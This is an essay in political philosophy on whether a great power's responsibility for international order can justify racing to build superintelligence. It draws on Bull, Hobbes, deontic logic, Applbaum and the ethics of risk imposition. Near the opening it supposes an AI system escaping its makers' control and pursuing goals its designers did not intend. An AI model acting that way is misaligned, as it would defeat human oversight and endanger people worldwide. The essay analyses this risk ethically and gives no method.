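# Whether a responsibility for international order can justify creating new global risks

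## Great powers, international order and the claim to take risks for it

Powerful states have claimed special responsibilities in world politics for at least two centuries, as Bukovansky, Clark and colleagues observe in *Special responsibilities in world politics* (2012). When scholars discuss these responsibilities, they mostly mean the responsibility for keeping international order. Governments usually invoke it to deal with an existing problem, such as a war or a state that breaks the rules. It is less clear what the responsibility allows when the government invoking it would itself create a new danger.

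Advanced AI is the current case. Suppose a government says that it must build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, before any rival does, because it is responsible for a stable world and a rival would use the technology to upset it. Suppose also that the system could escape its makers' control and kill a large part of humanity. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's people and China about 17 per cent, so whichever of them ran the project, most of the people it endangered would be foreigners. Roughly four in five people live in neither country, and most of those belong to non-participating states, which take no part in building the technology but would suffer if it went wrong.

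The government in this example reasons that because it is responsible for order, it may impose the risks that keeping order is said to require. This is the permission argument. Few writers state it in full, so readers usually have to combine a claim about duty from one text with a claim about danger from another.

A great power is a state that has global military and economic weight and that others recognise as having a leading role in international affairs. International order is the set of rules and settled expectations that limit violence and let states coexist. It is a fairly modest good, because an orderly world can still be poor or unjust, but people who value order tend to think that little else can be achieved without it.

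A special responsibility is a duty that only some states have, because of their position, power or past acts. Gaskarth (2017), in *Rising Powers, Responsibility and International Society*, gives examples of each ground. States at the top of a hierarchy carry more responsibility for maintaining the society they lead. Rich countries are expected to help after a tsunami because they can. A state whose industry has damaged the environment has to deal with the damage. This last ground implies that a state that builds a dangerous AI system becomes responsible for the consequences, whatever responsibilities it had before.

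Transformative AI is AI able to change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and it includes superintelligence. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people, could bring changes on that scale or greater, and that superintelligence could follow soon after. They also report doubts, including that brilliant ideas must still get through procurement and production before they change an economy. They are most concerned about an AI pursuing goals its designers did not intend. They think human extinction could result, but they do not treat it as inevitable.

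### Great powers as managers of order

The most influential account of what great powers owe the rest of the world comes from Hedley Bull, an Australian theorist of international relations. In *The Great Powers and International Order*, a chapter of *The Anarchical Society*, Bull (1977) asked what great powers are and what role they play in international order. Morris, in *From 'Peace by Dictation' to International Organisation*, sets out the three parts of Bull's definition. Great powers are comparable in status and form a kind of club with a rule of membership; they are in the front rank of military strength; and other states recognise them to have "certain special rights and duties", which their own leaders and peoples also believe they have.

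The third part of the definition separates great powers from states that are merely strong. A state with an enormous army but no recognised duties would not qualify as a great power.

Bull thought that great powers serve order in two ways. They manage their relations with one another, mainly by preserving a general balance of power, and they use their preponderance over weaker states, alone or together, to give some direction to international affairs. A sceptic would point out that strong states would probably do both anyway, for their own ends. Bull in effect answered, in a passage Gaskarth quotes, that great powers that do not perform special duties cannot expect others to concede them special rights.

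Great powers have sometimes resisted a duty to intervene. Dunne's *Distributing Duties and Counting Costs* describes the drafting of the 2005 United Nations text on the responsibility to protect, the principle that states must shield populations from genocide and similar crimes. An earlier draft recognised a "shared responsibility to take collective action". John Bolton, then the American ambassador to the UN, insisted on a change, arguing that great powers may have a right to intervene but cannot be bound by a duty to do so. The other permanent members of the Security Council showed no readiness to be bound either.

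By 1980 Bull himself had grown disenchanted with the United States and the Soviet Union, and he published an essay on them titled "The Great Irresponsibles?". Gaskarth argues that China risks earning the same label by treating responsibility as incompatible with the use of force. He also mentions the harsher view of the scholar Ken Booth, who has called the great powers gangsters and the society of states a protection racket.

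The charge of irresponsibility does two kinds of damage to a government that wants to take risks in the name of order. If the special rights depend on performing the duties, a state that neglects the duties loses its ground for claiming the rights. The second problem concerns whether order needs the great powers as much as they suppose. Gaskarth notes that great powers regularly fail to act responsibly and that international society exists all the same. I would not lean on that too heavily, if only because

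 order may have survived the cold war partly by luck. Still, a government that says order will collapse unless it leads has to explain why order did not collapse the last time the leaders behaved badly.

### Who confers the responsibility

A government can sincerely believe that it is responsible for the world even if no one else believes it. Whether its belief is enough to make it responsible depends on where special responsibilities come from, and theorists disagree about that.

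Morris arranges accounts of great-power responsibility from those based on material power to those based on social acceptance. At the material end, Kenneth Waltz argues that the strongest states manage international affairs because they have a big stake in the system and the ability to act for its sake. In his account, they can often command other states but have no right to. Inis Claude goes further, arguing that because the great powers do so much to determine the state of the world, others assign them a duty to look after it. Robert Jackson adds that such powers are accountable to other states for their behaviour and its consequences. At the social end, Ian Clark holds that recognition of a great power's special responsibilities comes from both its peers and lesser states.

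Bukovansky and colleagues, including Clark, are near that end. Dunne quotes their definition of special responsibilities as "a differentiated set of obligations, the allocation of which is collectively agreed". Unlike general responsibilities, which fall on every member of a social order, special ones fall only on particular members. In a passage quoted in Stephen Walt's 2013 review, their book *Special Responsibilities* also sets out to show how American power is "contingent upon its international social acceptance". If they are right, a state cannot acquire a special responsibility by announcing one, because the states that will live with the consequences have some say in whether it has that responsibility.

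The history offers some support. In the 1930s Japan claimed special responsibilities over weaker countries in East Asia, copying the language European powers had used about their League of Nations mandates. Few people now would accept that Japan had those responsibilities just because it claimed them. The planners of the United Nations learned a related lesson in the 1940s. Morris shows that Franklin Roosevelt at first wanted a "peace by dictation", imposed by the great powers unencumbered by an international organisation. American, British and Soviet leaders came to see, to varying degrees, that superior strength and agreement among themselves would not be enough, and that other states had to recognise their leadership.

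States gave that recognition under considerable pressure. According to *Great Powers in World Politics*, a group of states led by the Australian foreign minister H. V. Evatt tried to limit the veto of the Security Council's permanent members and failed. Acceptance under such pressure falls well short of free consent, and anyone who bases responsibility on acceptance has to explain how much of it counts.

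Recognition also varies by subject. In Walt's summary of the book's three cases, the Non-Proliferation Treaty formally gives different obligations to states with and without nuclear weapons, governments fight over how to divide the burden of climate change, and it is no longer clear that any single actor is responsible for global finance. So wide acceptance of a state's leading role in nuclear matters does not give it an accepted role in deciding what risks the world should run with AI. No treaty sorts states into classes for superintelligence as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does for nuclear weapons.

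Walt, a realist, doubts that the language of responsibility explains much of what states do. The United States and Russia, for example, may have cut their arsenals to save money and steady their relations. He finds that material capability remains the most important single factor in whether a state can take on a special role, and he adds that governments sometimes use claims of special responsibility to exempt themselves from norms that weaker states must follow. In the book's *Conclusion* (2012), Bukovansky and colleagues reply to the general suspicion that "special responsibility" is a euphemism for American authority. Their example is Robert Gates, the former US defence secretary, who had to appeal to shared ideas of legitimacy to win NATO allies' cooperation when he urged them to carry more of the alliance's burdens.

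Both sides can be partly right. Walt's objection is about motive, and a self-interested government may still have a duty. But his remark about exemptions is a good reason to scrutinize any state that cites its responsibilities when asking for more freedom than others get.

Bukovansky and colleagues would assign these responsibilities to the actors whose capabilities can do most for the people most vulnerable to a global risk. By that standard, the duty is owed to the non-participating states in the superintelligence example, so it is strange to cite it, without further argument, as a reason for endangering them.

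### What governments and advocates say about AI

American presidents have used the language of responsibility. Dunne recounts that Harry Truman, at the opening session of the UN General Assembly, said that history had made the United States one of the stronger nations and so placed on it "special responsibilities to conserve our strength and to use it rightly". Truman counted staying strong as one of these responsibilities, and someone who thinks that AI will determine which states are strong could extend that responsibility to building AI first.

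Most public statements about AI make a different argument. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, comparing it to the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. The recommendation, as Rendall and colleagues quote it, does not mention any duty to other states.

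Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, came closer to the responsibility claim in an essay series of June 2024, in a part titled "The free world must prevail". He wanted the United States to compete fiercely to stay ahead, partly because a healthy lead would leave room to "get safety right". The leader could use some of its advantage for extra safety work at the critical stage. Washington could then negotiate from strength and oversee an international safety regime for superintelligence. He also feared that the technology could make totalitarian rule permanent. People outside the United States could share the benefits of safety and of avoiding such rule, and a state that secured them would be doing something like Bull's managing. Aschenbrenner wrote as a private advocate, though, and he does not say outright that a leader must take the risk to fulfil its responsibility. That argument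 has to be reconstructed from what he says about leads, safety and tyranny.

The Trump administration adopted the race but little else from Aschenbrenner's case. It titled its 2025 AI action plan *Winning the Race*, and Rendall and colleagues quote its determination to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" and its aim of "global AI dominance". In September 2026 Donald Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and said that the United States was leading China and everyone else and would continue to. Rendall and colleagues find little sign that the administration cares whether a superintelligence would be aligned, meaning that its goals would match the ones people intended. Concern about alignment was the part of Aschenbrenner's case that offered the most to other countries.

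Rendall and colleagues see no obvious public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of China being in such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". This may be changing, since they also cite an October 2025 NBC News report that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. They also cite a December 2025 *Nature* article on China's plan to lead the world on AI regulation. A bid to lead on regulation can also be self-interested, but it does not depend on building the most dangerous system first.

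Officials can defend the same policy by appealing to national interest or to responsibility for international order, but the two appeals rest on different reasons. An official who appeals to national interest names a benefit to the official's own country. One who appeals to responsibility for order names a benefit that other states share, and accepts, at least in principle, that those states may judge how well the responsibility is carried out. "Dominance" could in theory serve order, and some people sincerely think that American dominance has done so, but a government that wants credit for acting responsibly toward that order has to explain how its dominance serves it.

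The official American lines that Rendall and colleagues quote are about winning, leading and acquiring, so by this test none of them is a claim of responsibility for order. The sample is small, and Rendall and colleagues chose it to document talk of a race, so it cannot show how often officials appeal to responsibility in other speeches. It does suggest that the full claim is less common than talk of racing, and that its clearest versions come from advocates.

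The claim that a risk protects international order is rarer, but it matters most to people outside the great powers. A citizen of Kenya or Peru has no reason to accept a risk of death so that the United States or China can win. The only good reason for them to accept it, if there is one, is that the risk protects an order in which they also have a stake.

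## Does a duty to keep order bring permission to use dangerous means?

Reconstructed in full, the permission argument has four premises:

1. The state has a special responsibility for international order.
2. Whoever must secure an end may use the means that the end needs.
3. The dangerous project is a means that order needs.
4. The risk to other people does not cancel the permission.

If all four are true, the state may go ahead with the project.

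Premise 1 depends partly on whether other states recognise the responsibility. *The ethics of special responsibilities* (Bukovansky, Clark and colleagues, 2012) found that both this recognition and the ethical case for the responsibility vary by subject. Premise 3 is mostly a question of fact, and premise 4 raises the question of people's rights against being put at risk.

Even if the state has the responsibility and order requires the project, the argument still needs premise 2 to get from "we must keep order" to "we may do this". No other premise supports that step. People rarely defend premise 2, probably because it sounds like common sense. For example, a parent who must feed a child may surely buy food.

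### Hobbes, the World Court and the logic of duty

The classic statement of premise 2 is in Hobbes's *Leviathan. The Second Part* (1651). Hobbes imagined people without a government, living in a condition of war because nothing holds them to their agreements. They escape by agreeing with one another to hand their power to one man or assembly, the sovereign, for the sake of peace and defence. The sovereign may then do whatever he thinks necessary to preserve the peace, because "whosoever has right to the end has right to the means".

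That sentence starts from a right to the end, whereas premise 2 starts from a duty. Hobbes makes the inference from duty later in the same chapter, where he describes the sovereign as "charged with the end" and concludes that the sovereign has the power to use the means he thinks fittest. Hobbes also goes further than premise 2 by letting the sovereign decide which means are necessary. He derives many of the sovereign's powers from this, including control over books, property, the courts and war.

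In 1788, while defending the proposed American constitution, James Madison called it an axiom of law and reason that "wherever the end is required, the means are authorised". The University of Chicago Press reprints the passage under *Article 1, Section 8, Clause 18*, the clause that lets Congress make the laws it needs to carry out its other powers. Madison thought the government would have had this power even if the constitution had not mentioned it.

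International law has a doctrine of the same form, called implied powers. Its best-known source is the International Court of Justice's *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949). After attacks on people working for the UN, the General Assembly asked the court whether the organisation could bring a claim against the government responsible. The court answered that the UN must have the powers "essential to the performance of its duties", even where the UN Charter does not list them.

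The judges reasoned from what the UN needed to do its work. It could not function, they said, if some fifty-eight foreign ministries had to act together every time it had a complaint. It also sent its agents to dangerous places, and an agent who had to rely on his own government for protection might lose his independence from it. The court held unanimously that the UN could claim for damage to itself, and by eleven votes to four that it could also claim for the harm to the victims.

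The last piece of support for premise 2 comes from deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with duty and permission. *Deontic Logic* (2006), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the field's most studied system. In that system, whatever is obligatory is also permissible, and a duty to bring something about is also a duty to bring about whatever logically follows from it. Together these rules seem to support a stronger claim than premise 2. If a state must keep order and cannot do so without a dangerous project, it seems to be required, and not just permitted, to carry out the project.

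### Why the logic works only for all-things-considered duties

The standard system explains duty by sorting possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be, into acceptable and unacceptable ones. An act is obligatory if it happens in every acceptable world, and permissible if it happens in at least one. The system assumes that there is always at least one acceptable world.

Write O for "it is obligatory that" and P for "it is permissible that". Let E be "the state keeps order" and M be "the state carries out the project". The argument for permission is then short:

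1. The state keeps order in every acceptable world, so O(E).
2. In every world where the state keeps order, it carries out the project.
3. So the state carries out the project in every acceptable world, which means O(M).
4. Since there is at least one acceptable world, P(M) is true as well.

Line 2 needs repair. In the standard system, a duty extends only to what logically follows from fulfilling it, and keeping order does not logically require building a weapon. Any connection between the two would be causal. A defender can fix this by excluding the worlds that the state cannot bring about, so that every remaining orderly world contains the project.

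The spreading rule has odd results even where the connection is logical. In the encyclopedia entry's example, Jones must help Smith, who has been robbed. Jones cannot help a robbed Smith unless somebody robs Smith, so the rule makes the robbery obligatory too. Some logicians think the example formalizes Jones's duty incorrectly, and others reject the rule. Similarly, a state may have a duty to contain the danger from a weapon, but it would be absurd to infer that somebody had a duty, or even permission, to build the weapon.

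Even if a defender can deal with all this, the argument still depends on what makes a world acceptable. If O stands for what the state must do all things considered, a world in which the state does wrong in that sense is not acceptable. So anyone who asserts line 1 is already committed to the view that the state can keep order without doing wrong. If order cannot exist without the project, that commitment already includes the permission that line 4 is supposed to establish.

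Now suppose instead that the project would wrong the people it endangers. The same rules give the opposite result:

1. The state does not carry out the project in any acceptable world, so O(not-M).
2. In every world where the state keeps order, it carries out the project.
3. So the state does not keep order in any acceptable world.
4. So O(E) is false, and the state has no all-things-considered duty to keep order.

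Someone who is sure of the duty to keep order will conclude that the project is permissible, while someone who is sure that the project is wrong will conclude that the duty has lapsed. Both inferences are valid, so logic alone cannot settle which starting point is true.

When the responsibility lapses in this way, the state no longer has to secure order by whatever means necessary, but it should still do what it can by permissible means, such as negotiating, deterring attacks and helping its allies. It can no longer justify building something dangerous by saying that it would otherwise fail in its responsibility, because on this view it fails only if it has a permissible way to keep order and does not use it.

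Most duties that come with a role are weaker than the duties the logic describes. They are pro tanto duties, which have real weight but can be outweighed by other duties or by people's rights. *Deontic Logic* gives the example of someone who has promised to meet a friend for lunch and whose child then starts to choke. The promise still matters, but getting the child to hospital matters more. If premise 2 applied to every pro tanto duty, the parent would be allowed to leave the child if that were the only way to reach the restaurant on time.

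Pro tanto duties also often conflict, and the standard system cannot handle such conflicts. From a duty to do something and a duty not to do it, one can derive a duty to do anything. Some logicians have built systems that tolerate conflict. Others keep the standard system but apply it only to all-things-considered duties, so someone must decide which duty takes priority before the logic applies.

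A responsibility for order seems to be only pro tanto at the outset, meaning that other considerations can outweigh it. A state acquires it through its power, its past acts or the recognition of others, and none of these involves checking every method the state might later want to use. A defender could reply that order is special because so many other goods depend on it. This has some force as a point about how much order matters, but that would still have to be weighed against what the project puts at risk, which in the case of superintelligence includes order itself.

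Premise 2 can therefore be read in two ways. If "must" and "may" both mean all things considered, the premise is true, but premise 4 is redundant, because a permission that already takes the risk into account cannot be cancelled by it. Premise 1 then requires an all-things-considered duty to keep order, which nobody can establish without first showing that the project is permissible. If "must" expresses only a pro tanto duty, premise 1 is much easier to believe, but it follows only that the state has a reason to carry out the project. The conclusion then depends almost entirely on premise 4, which a defender has to argue for separately. The argument seems stronger than it is if it uses "must" in the weak sense in premise 1 and the strong sense in premise 2.

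### Where Hobbes's sovereign and the United Nations got their powers

Hobbes and the World Court were both writing about a body that had received its task from others, so their arguments may help less here than they seem to, even though neither relied on deontic logic.

For Hobbes, each subject authorises the sovereign's actions and counts as their author. A subject who complains of injury is therefore complaining about something he did himself, and Hobbes thought it impossible to injure oneself, which removes the objection to harsh methods. Even those who vote against the sovereign are bound, he argued, because by joining the assembly they tacitly agreed to accept the majority's choice. A sovereign with the same task but no authorisation could not answer complaints this way. The people of Kenya and Peru, for example, have never joined an assembly that put the United States or China in charge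 of their safety.

This would not have troubled Hobbes, who gave outsiders very little protection. Someone who refuses to submit stays in the condition of war, where anyone may destroy him "without injustice". He also thought that states behave towards one another much as families did before governments existed, and that they may justly weaken their neighbours for their own security.

So a Hobbesian could defend the dangerous project after all, but without appealing to responsibility. In Hobbes's condition of war, everyone may do what their safety seems to require, so the rival may build the same system, and a third state such as Peru may sabotage both. A great power that relies on this argument can't also claim that its position entitles it to do things that other states may not.

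The International Court of Justice also traced the UN's implied powers to the states that created it. It concluded that the members had "endowed" the organisation with the capacity to bring claims, and that the UN's rights and duties depend on the purposes its founding documents specify or imply. The members had also promised in the Charter to give the UN every assistance. The UN's implied powers therefore followed from what its members had agreed to. Madison's axiom applies in a similar setting, where a people gives its government certain tasks through a constitution.

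One part of the court's opinion does help the permission argument a little. The judges held that the UN could bring claims against non-member states, even though those states had not agreed to its creation. They reasoned that fifty states, representing the vast majority of the international community, had the power to create a body that existed in law for non-members too.

But the power that outsiders faced was modest. The court had in mind the usual ways of pursuing a claim, such as protest, negotiation and arbitration, and it assumed that the state was already responsible for the harm. Seeking compensation from an outsider who has done wrong is a much narrower power than putting innocent outsiders in danger. The case also involved fifty states, so it gives less support to a single great power.

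Even so, the American judge Green Hackworth thought the majority had gone too far. Hackworth (1949), in *Dissenting Opinion by Judge Hackworth*, agreed that the UN could claim for its own losses, but not that it could claim on behalf of its injured employees. He argued that implied powers extend only to what is necessary for using the powers that states have expressly granted. He saw no such necessity here, because the employees' own governments could still bring their claims in the ordinary way. If the UN wanted the extra power, he added, it could ask the states to agree to it.

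Hackworth was outvoted, but his test can usefully be applied to anyone who claims an implied power. It has three questions: what power was expressly granted, whether other methods were available, and why the claimant did not simply ask for the power. A government that wants to impose the risks of superintelligence on everyone would struggle to answer the first and last, even if it could show necessity.

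### Can a role make it permissible to wrong outsiders?

Some people would say that this is too legalistic. They would argue that great powers have a role, and that roles change what people may do. Lawyers may attack the credibility of truthful witnesses, and soldiers may kill. Perhaps great powers, as managers of international order, may take risks that would be wrong for anyone else.

In *Ethics for Adversaries*, the political philosopher Applbaum (2000) examines this sort of claim in law, business and government. He concludes that roles "ordinarily cannot mint moral permissions" for acts that would otherwise be wrong. To illustrate this, he imagines two countries. In Badland, everyone cheats and harms others for their own gain, while in Roland, people do the same things to one another but always on behalf of a client. One Rolander lobbies for a law that lets her client dispose of poisons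 quickly, despite the risk to a third person's health. The Rolanders are proud of their devotion to duty, but their victims are no better off than Badland's.

Applbaum asks how anyone could have a duty to do for a client what it would be wrong to do for oneself. A promise to the client is not enough to create such a duty, because a promise to wrong somebody else, such as a contract killer's, has no moral force. Similarly, a great power's promise to keep order may bind it to its allies, but it does not reduce what the power owes to everyone else.

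Another defence is to describe the act differently. A lawyer who misleads a jury may call it zealous advocacy. Applbaum answers that the new description does not make the old one false, so people can still judge the act under both. "Managing international order" and "exposing a billion Africans to a risk of death" may both accurately describe the same project.

He also denies that roles have any built-in moral content. His main example is Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris, who served Louis XVI for years and then, after the Revolution, guillotined each faction's defeated opponents in turn. Sanson did his job well throughout, but no one could tell from the rules of the job whether he should have done it.

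Several of the excuses Applbaum lists also come up in the debate about AI. A campaign strategist who smears an opponent, for example, may say that if she does not do it, someone else will. Applbaum thinks this may be true but justifies little. It would justify much more if someone else would do it even more viciously, but he denies that this is usually so in the strategist's case, and it does not follow from the fact that someone else would do it. A government that races to build superintelligence because a rival would otherwise build it likewise needs to show that the rival's version would be worse for the people at risk.

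Applbaum assumes that moral justification means giving each person who bears a burden a reason that she could reasonably accept. He concedes that if morality were only about adding up benefits and burdens, there would be no deep objection to a harmful role whose benefits at least equaled its burdens. But that view does not support premise 2 either, because it would permit any state to take the risk if the outcome were good enough, whether or not the state had a responsibility for order.

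Applbaum's "ordinarily" also leaves room for exceptions. He thinks fair play can sometimes create a permission among people who willingly benefit from a shared scheme and accept its burdens. Small states do benefit from international order, so a defender of great powers could try this argument, but a country that gains from open sea lanes has not thereby joined a scheme for building superintelligence. Applbaum also allows that harming people in normally forbidden ways can be justified if, for example, obeying the prohibition would defeat its purpose. Any actor in the same position could appeal to that exception, not only a great power.

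The best reply to Applbaum is that some roles plainly do widen permissions. A police officer may detain a suspect in circumstances where a passer-by may not. *The Ethics of Criminal Defense*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, notes that even critics of lawyers' special licence tend to make an exception for criminal defence, but argues that the usual reasons for the exception are not good enough. Still, it would be hard to believe that roles never change what people may do. The important questions are how roles change permissions and whether great powers are in a similar position.

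### The ambulance, the backfire and the boat

An ambulance driver with a dying patient may go through a red light. In many countries other drivers may not, so the role does seem to create a permission. But that permission comes from a traffic law that covers everyone at the junction, including the people the ambulance might hit. They can hear the siren and get out of the way, and any of them might need an ambulance one day. Under the law, the driver should also slow down and look.

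Now suppose the ambulance crosses into a country whose law gives foreign ambulances no exemption. The driver has the same duty to the patient but no longer has the special permission. The driver might still be right to cross an empty junction, but so would a taxi driver with the same patient. If children were crossing the road, the patient's need would not justify either of them in driving on.

A firefighter who lights a backfire comes closer to the AI case, because she creates one danger to fight another. She burns a strip of land in front of a wildfire so that it runs out of fuel. If a bored teenager did the same thing, it would be arson. Her training makes the fire less likely to spread, and the public authority responsible for the land gave her the job. The wildfire would probably have burned that strip anyway, and the people living nearby are the ones she is trying to save.

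Suppose, though, that she could stop the wildfire only by starting a fire in the next valley, which the wildfire would never have reached. The families there have not agreed to this and cannot escape. Her job, training and duty to the town are unchanged, but few people would think they entitle her to burn down the valley. If there is no other way to save the town, she has no duty to save it by that means, and nobody could fairly accuse her of neglecting her job by refusing.

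If a swimmer is drowning, it seems fine for a lifeguard to take a stranger's boat without asking, but it would also be fine for a competent bystander to take it. The permission comes from the emergency, in which a life is at stake and the owner temporarily loses the use of a boat. The lifeguard's job brings a duty to rescue that the bystander may not have, but no extra claim to the boat. If the lifeguard damages it, someone should pay the owner.

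If the owner's daughter is asleep in the boat and the sea is rough enough to drown her, the lifeguard may not take her along. He has to wake her and get her ashore, or find another way to reach the swimmer. Being responsible for everyone in the water does not entitle him to endanger someone who was safe on the beach.

Applbaum can accept all three rescues. When a rescuer's role permits more than others may do, that permission comes from an authority or a set of rules that also covers the people at risk. Without such an arrangement, the rescuer may do roughly what anyone else with the same skills could do in the same emergency. A great power that wants to build superintelligence for the sake of order has no equivalent of the traffic law, since most of the people it would endanger live under governments that have never agreed to such an exemption. It can still argue that the emergency is grave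 enough to justify the risk, but it has to make that case to the people it would endanger, and its special responsibility does not make the case any easier.

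## When exposing other people to a risk is wrong

Premise 4 of the permission argument is that the risk to other people does not cancel a state's permission to go ahead. Whether this is true depends on when it is wrong to impose a risk on people, that is, to expose them to a chance of harm they would not otherwise face.

Exposing other people to a risk cannot always be wrong, because every driver slightly raises the chance that a pedestrian will die. Making toast carries a tiny chance of starting a fire that kills the neighbour, as Smith (2024) points out in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*. A right against all risk would forbid almost everything people do, which philosophers call the paralysis problem. Holm, in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, thinks the idea of such a right may have to be abandoned unless somebody can explain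 how much risk is too much.

Approving whichever option has the best total of expected benefits and harms does not work either. An expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. Sven Ove Hansson's entry *Risk* (2007) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how this method can go wrong. Suppose an official must expose either one person to a 90 per cent chance of death or a hundred people to a 1 per cent chance each. The first choice has 0.9 expected deaths and the second has 1, so minimizing expected deaths would mean putting nearly the whole danger on one person. An encyclopedia article titled *Risk Ethics* adds that this approach makes no moral distinction between gambling with your own life and gambling with someone else's. A government could use it to justify sacrificing a few foreigners whenever enough people at home would benefit.

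### Rights against risk

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asked how improbable a harm must be before imposing the risk of it stops violating the victim's rights. He saw a difficulty with setting any threshold. In the natural rights tradition he was discussing, stealing even a penny or a pin violates the owner's rights, and if there is no minimum size for a harm, there is no obvious reason to set a minimum probability.

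Judith Jarvis Thomson, another American philosopher, studied what she called pure risk, in which the harm never happens. Suppose a man plays Russian roulette on a sleeping neighbour. The chamber is empty and the neighbour never finds out, so he suffers no injury or fear. Still, it is hard to deny that the man wronged him.

Nozick and Thomson both discussed a version of the game with a much lower risk. As Smith describes it, the man picks at random from a hundred thousand six-chamber revolvers, only one of which holds a bullet, so the risk is one in 600,000. If a risk violated rights only above a threshold of one in 500,000, the game would violate nobody's rights, yet the neighbour could surely use force to stop it.

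Thomson suggested, and David McCarthy later argued, that the difference between the man with the revolver and a driver is intention. The man means to put his neighbour at risk, while the driver only foresees the risk. This distinction would help a government that builds superintelligence, since it does not want anyone to be in danger. But Smith has a good counterexample. Suppose the man's toaster is broken and somebody offers him toast if he plays the game. He now wants only the toast, but his behaviour is hardly any better.

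Smith thinks the game differs from making toast because a death in the game would need no special explanation, however many revolvers there were. If the neighbour died in a toaster fire, people would ask about the wiring and why nobody put the fire out. Smith proposes that people have a right against risks like the game's, whose bad outcomes are normal results of the act.

His proposal is fairly new, and he admits that he has not fully explained why such a right should exist. It has an advantage for AI, where nobody knows the probabilities. If the makers of a superintelligence had no reliable way to align it, a disaster would need little special explanation, so the project would resemble the game. If they had well-tested methods and a disaster required an unlikely series of failures, the project would be more like the toaster.

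The puzzles about tiny probabilities matter less once the risk is as high as 1 per cent. That is roughly the risk of playing the game with seventeen revolvers, and five thousand times the threshold Smith gives as an example. The government also could not say that it had spread the danger thinly. Someone who dumps poison in a river may expose a million people to a one-in-a-million risk each, whereas a 1 per cent risk of extinction exposes everyone to the full 1 per cent.

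A defender can still say that rights sometimes give way. Thomson distinguished infringing a right, which can be justified, from violating it, which cannot. In McCarthy's example, if you will otherwise die, you may take a stranger's medicine without asking. Even Nozick, who came close to treating rights as absolute, left room for infringing them to avert "catastrophic moral horror". A permanent world tyranny might qualify, but human extinction would too, so the exception gives a government reason to avoid the project as well as to pursue it.

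### Fair exchange

Hansson's own answer begins with a right not to be exposed to risk, which other considerations can override. He argues that you may expose someone to a risk if it is part of a fair system of taking and imposing such risks that leaves her better off. For example, you may endanger me by driving because I may endanger you in the same way, and both of us are better off with cars than without them.

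A system of rules about risk can let people drive and make toast, even though both put others at some risk. But it can't let anyone sacrifice one person just because others gain more, since the system has to benefit that person too.

It is difficult to imagine a similar exchange for superintelligence, because states could not all use such a permission and still have a tolerable system, as drivers can. If the United States may impose a 1 per cent risk of extinction on Peru, then presumably Peru may impose one on the United States. If each of the 193 members of the United Nations used this permission once, and the risks were independent, the chance of extinction would be about 86 per cent.

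Hansson also allows people to exchange different kinds of risks and benefits, so a great power could offer Peru something else, such as new medicines or protection from attack. The exchange would have to be equitable and leave Peru better off. A great power's responsibility for order does not relax either condition. If anything, a state that claims to look after other countries should find it easier to accept these conditions.

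### Judging the risk before or after

Contractualists believe that an act is right only if it can be justified to each person it affects. They compare individual complaints instead of adding them up, so a thousand headaches never outweigh a death. They disagree about how to treat a risk when nobody knows whom it will harm.

Suppose a vaccine would spare each of a million children a painful month in bed but kill one of them. Contractualists who judge the risk beforehand, or *ex ante*, discount each child's complaint by the probability of harm. Each child faces a one-in-a-million chance of death and is certain to avoid the month in bed, so the programme seems permissible. Those who judge it afterwards, or *ex post*, compare the complaint of the child who dies with the complaints of children who would otherwise have spent a month in bed. The programme then seems wrong, because death is much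 worse.

Both views have implications that are hard to accept. On the ex ante view, the same programme would be wrong if a test revealed in advance which child would die, even though the number of deaths would not change. The ex post view appears to rule out many useful activities. *The Luckless and the Doomed* (2018) acknowledges this problem but argues that the ex post view is still worth considering.

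Ex ante and ex post contractualists have much less to disagree about when the risk is extinction. In the vaccine case, each child has a one-in-a-million chance of dying, but some child is certain to die. With a 1 per cent risk of extinction, each person's chance of dying is the same as the chance that anyone dies. An ex post contractualist who gives some weight to the 99 per cent chance that nothing goes wrong will therefore reach much the same conclusion as an ex ante one. An ex post contractualist who gives it no weight must forbid the project, along with many much safer ones.

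Compensation is another common way to make a risk acceptable. Endörfer, writing in the Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy, expects it to be important in any compromise that allows very beneficial activities to continue. A chemical company can pay the family of someone its factory kills. But after extinction nobody would be left to pay or be paid, so any compensation would have to come beforehand, through a share of the benefits.

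### The taxi and the Faust parameter

*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) applies these questions directly to AI. Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University in Sweden, asks you to imagine sitting in a taxi with your two closest relatives as a bridge ahead starts to open. You would of course say no if the driver offered to jump the gap, saving five minutes but with a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car.

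Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then deciding whether to release the model GPT-5. Altman did not know the probability of disaster. He stood to gain far more than five minutes, but he was also risking about eight billion lives. Unlike Altman, the driver asked his passengers. Häggström thinks all these differences give Altman more reason for restraint than the driver had.

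The second difference points less clearly in that direction. A taxi driver taking a passenger to hospital might be right to accept some risk to save five minutes, and the benefits of AI could be enormous. But a larger benefit makes it more important to ask what each person exposed to the risk would gain, and whether there is a safer way to get the same benefit.

Häggström does not demand zero risk, and he would not worry about a probability of one in 10<sup>30</sup>, which is far lower than the risk of crossing a street. A one-in-a-million risk of killing everyone is harder to judge. With eight billion people alive, it amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". But he doesn't think this settles the matter, because decision theorists disagree about whether to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses. Also counting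 10<sup>16</sup> possible future people would raise the figure to ten billion. Häggström now thinks that arguing about distant generations is a detour when AI could kill people who are alive today.

In *Should GPT exist?*, a blog post of February 2023, the American computer scientist Scott Aaronson defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept in return for answers to humanity's greatest questions. Aaronson, who was working on AI safety at OpenAI at the time, said that his own might be as high as 2 per cent.

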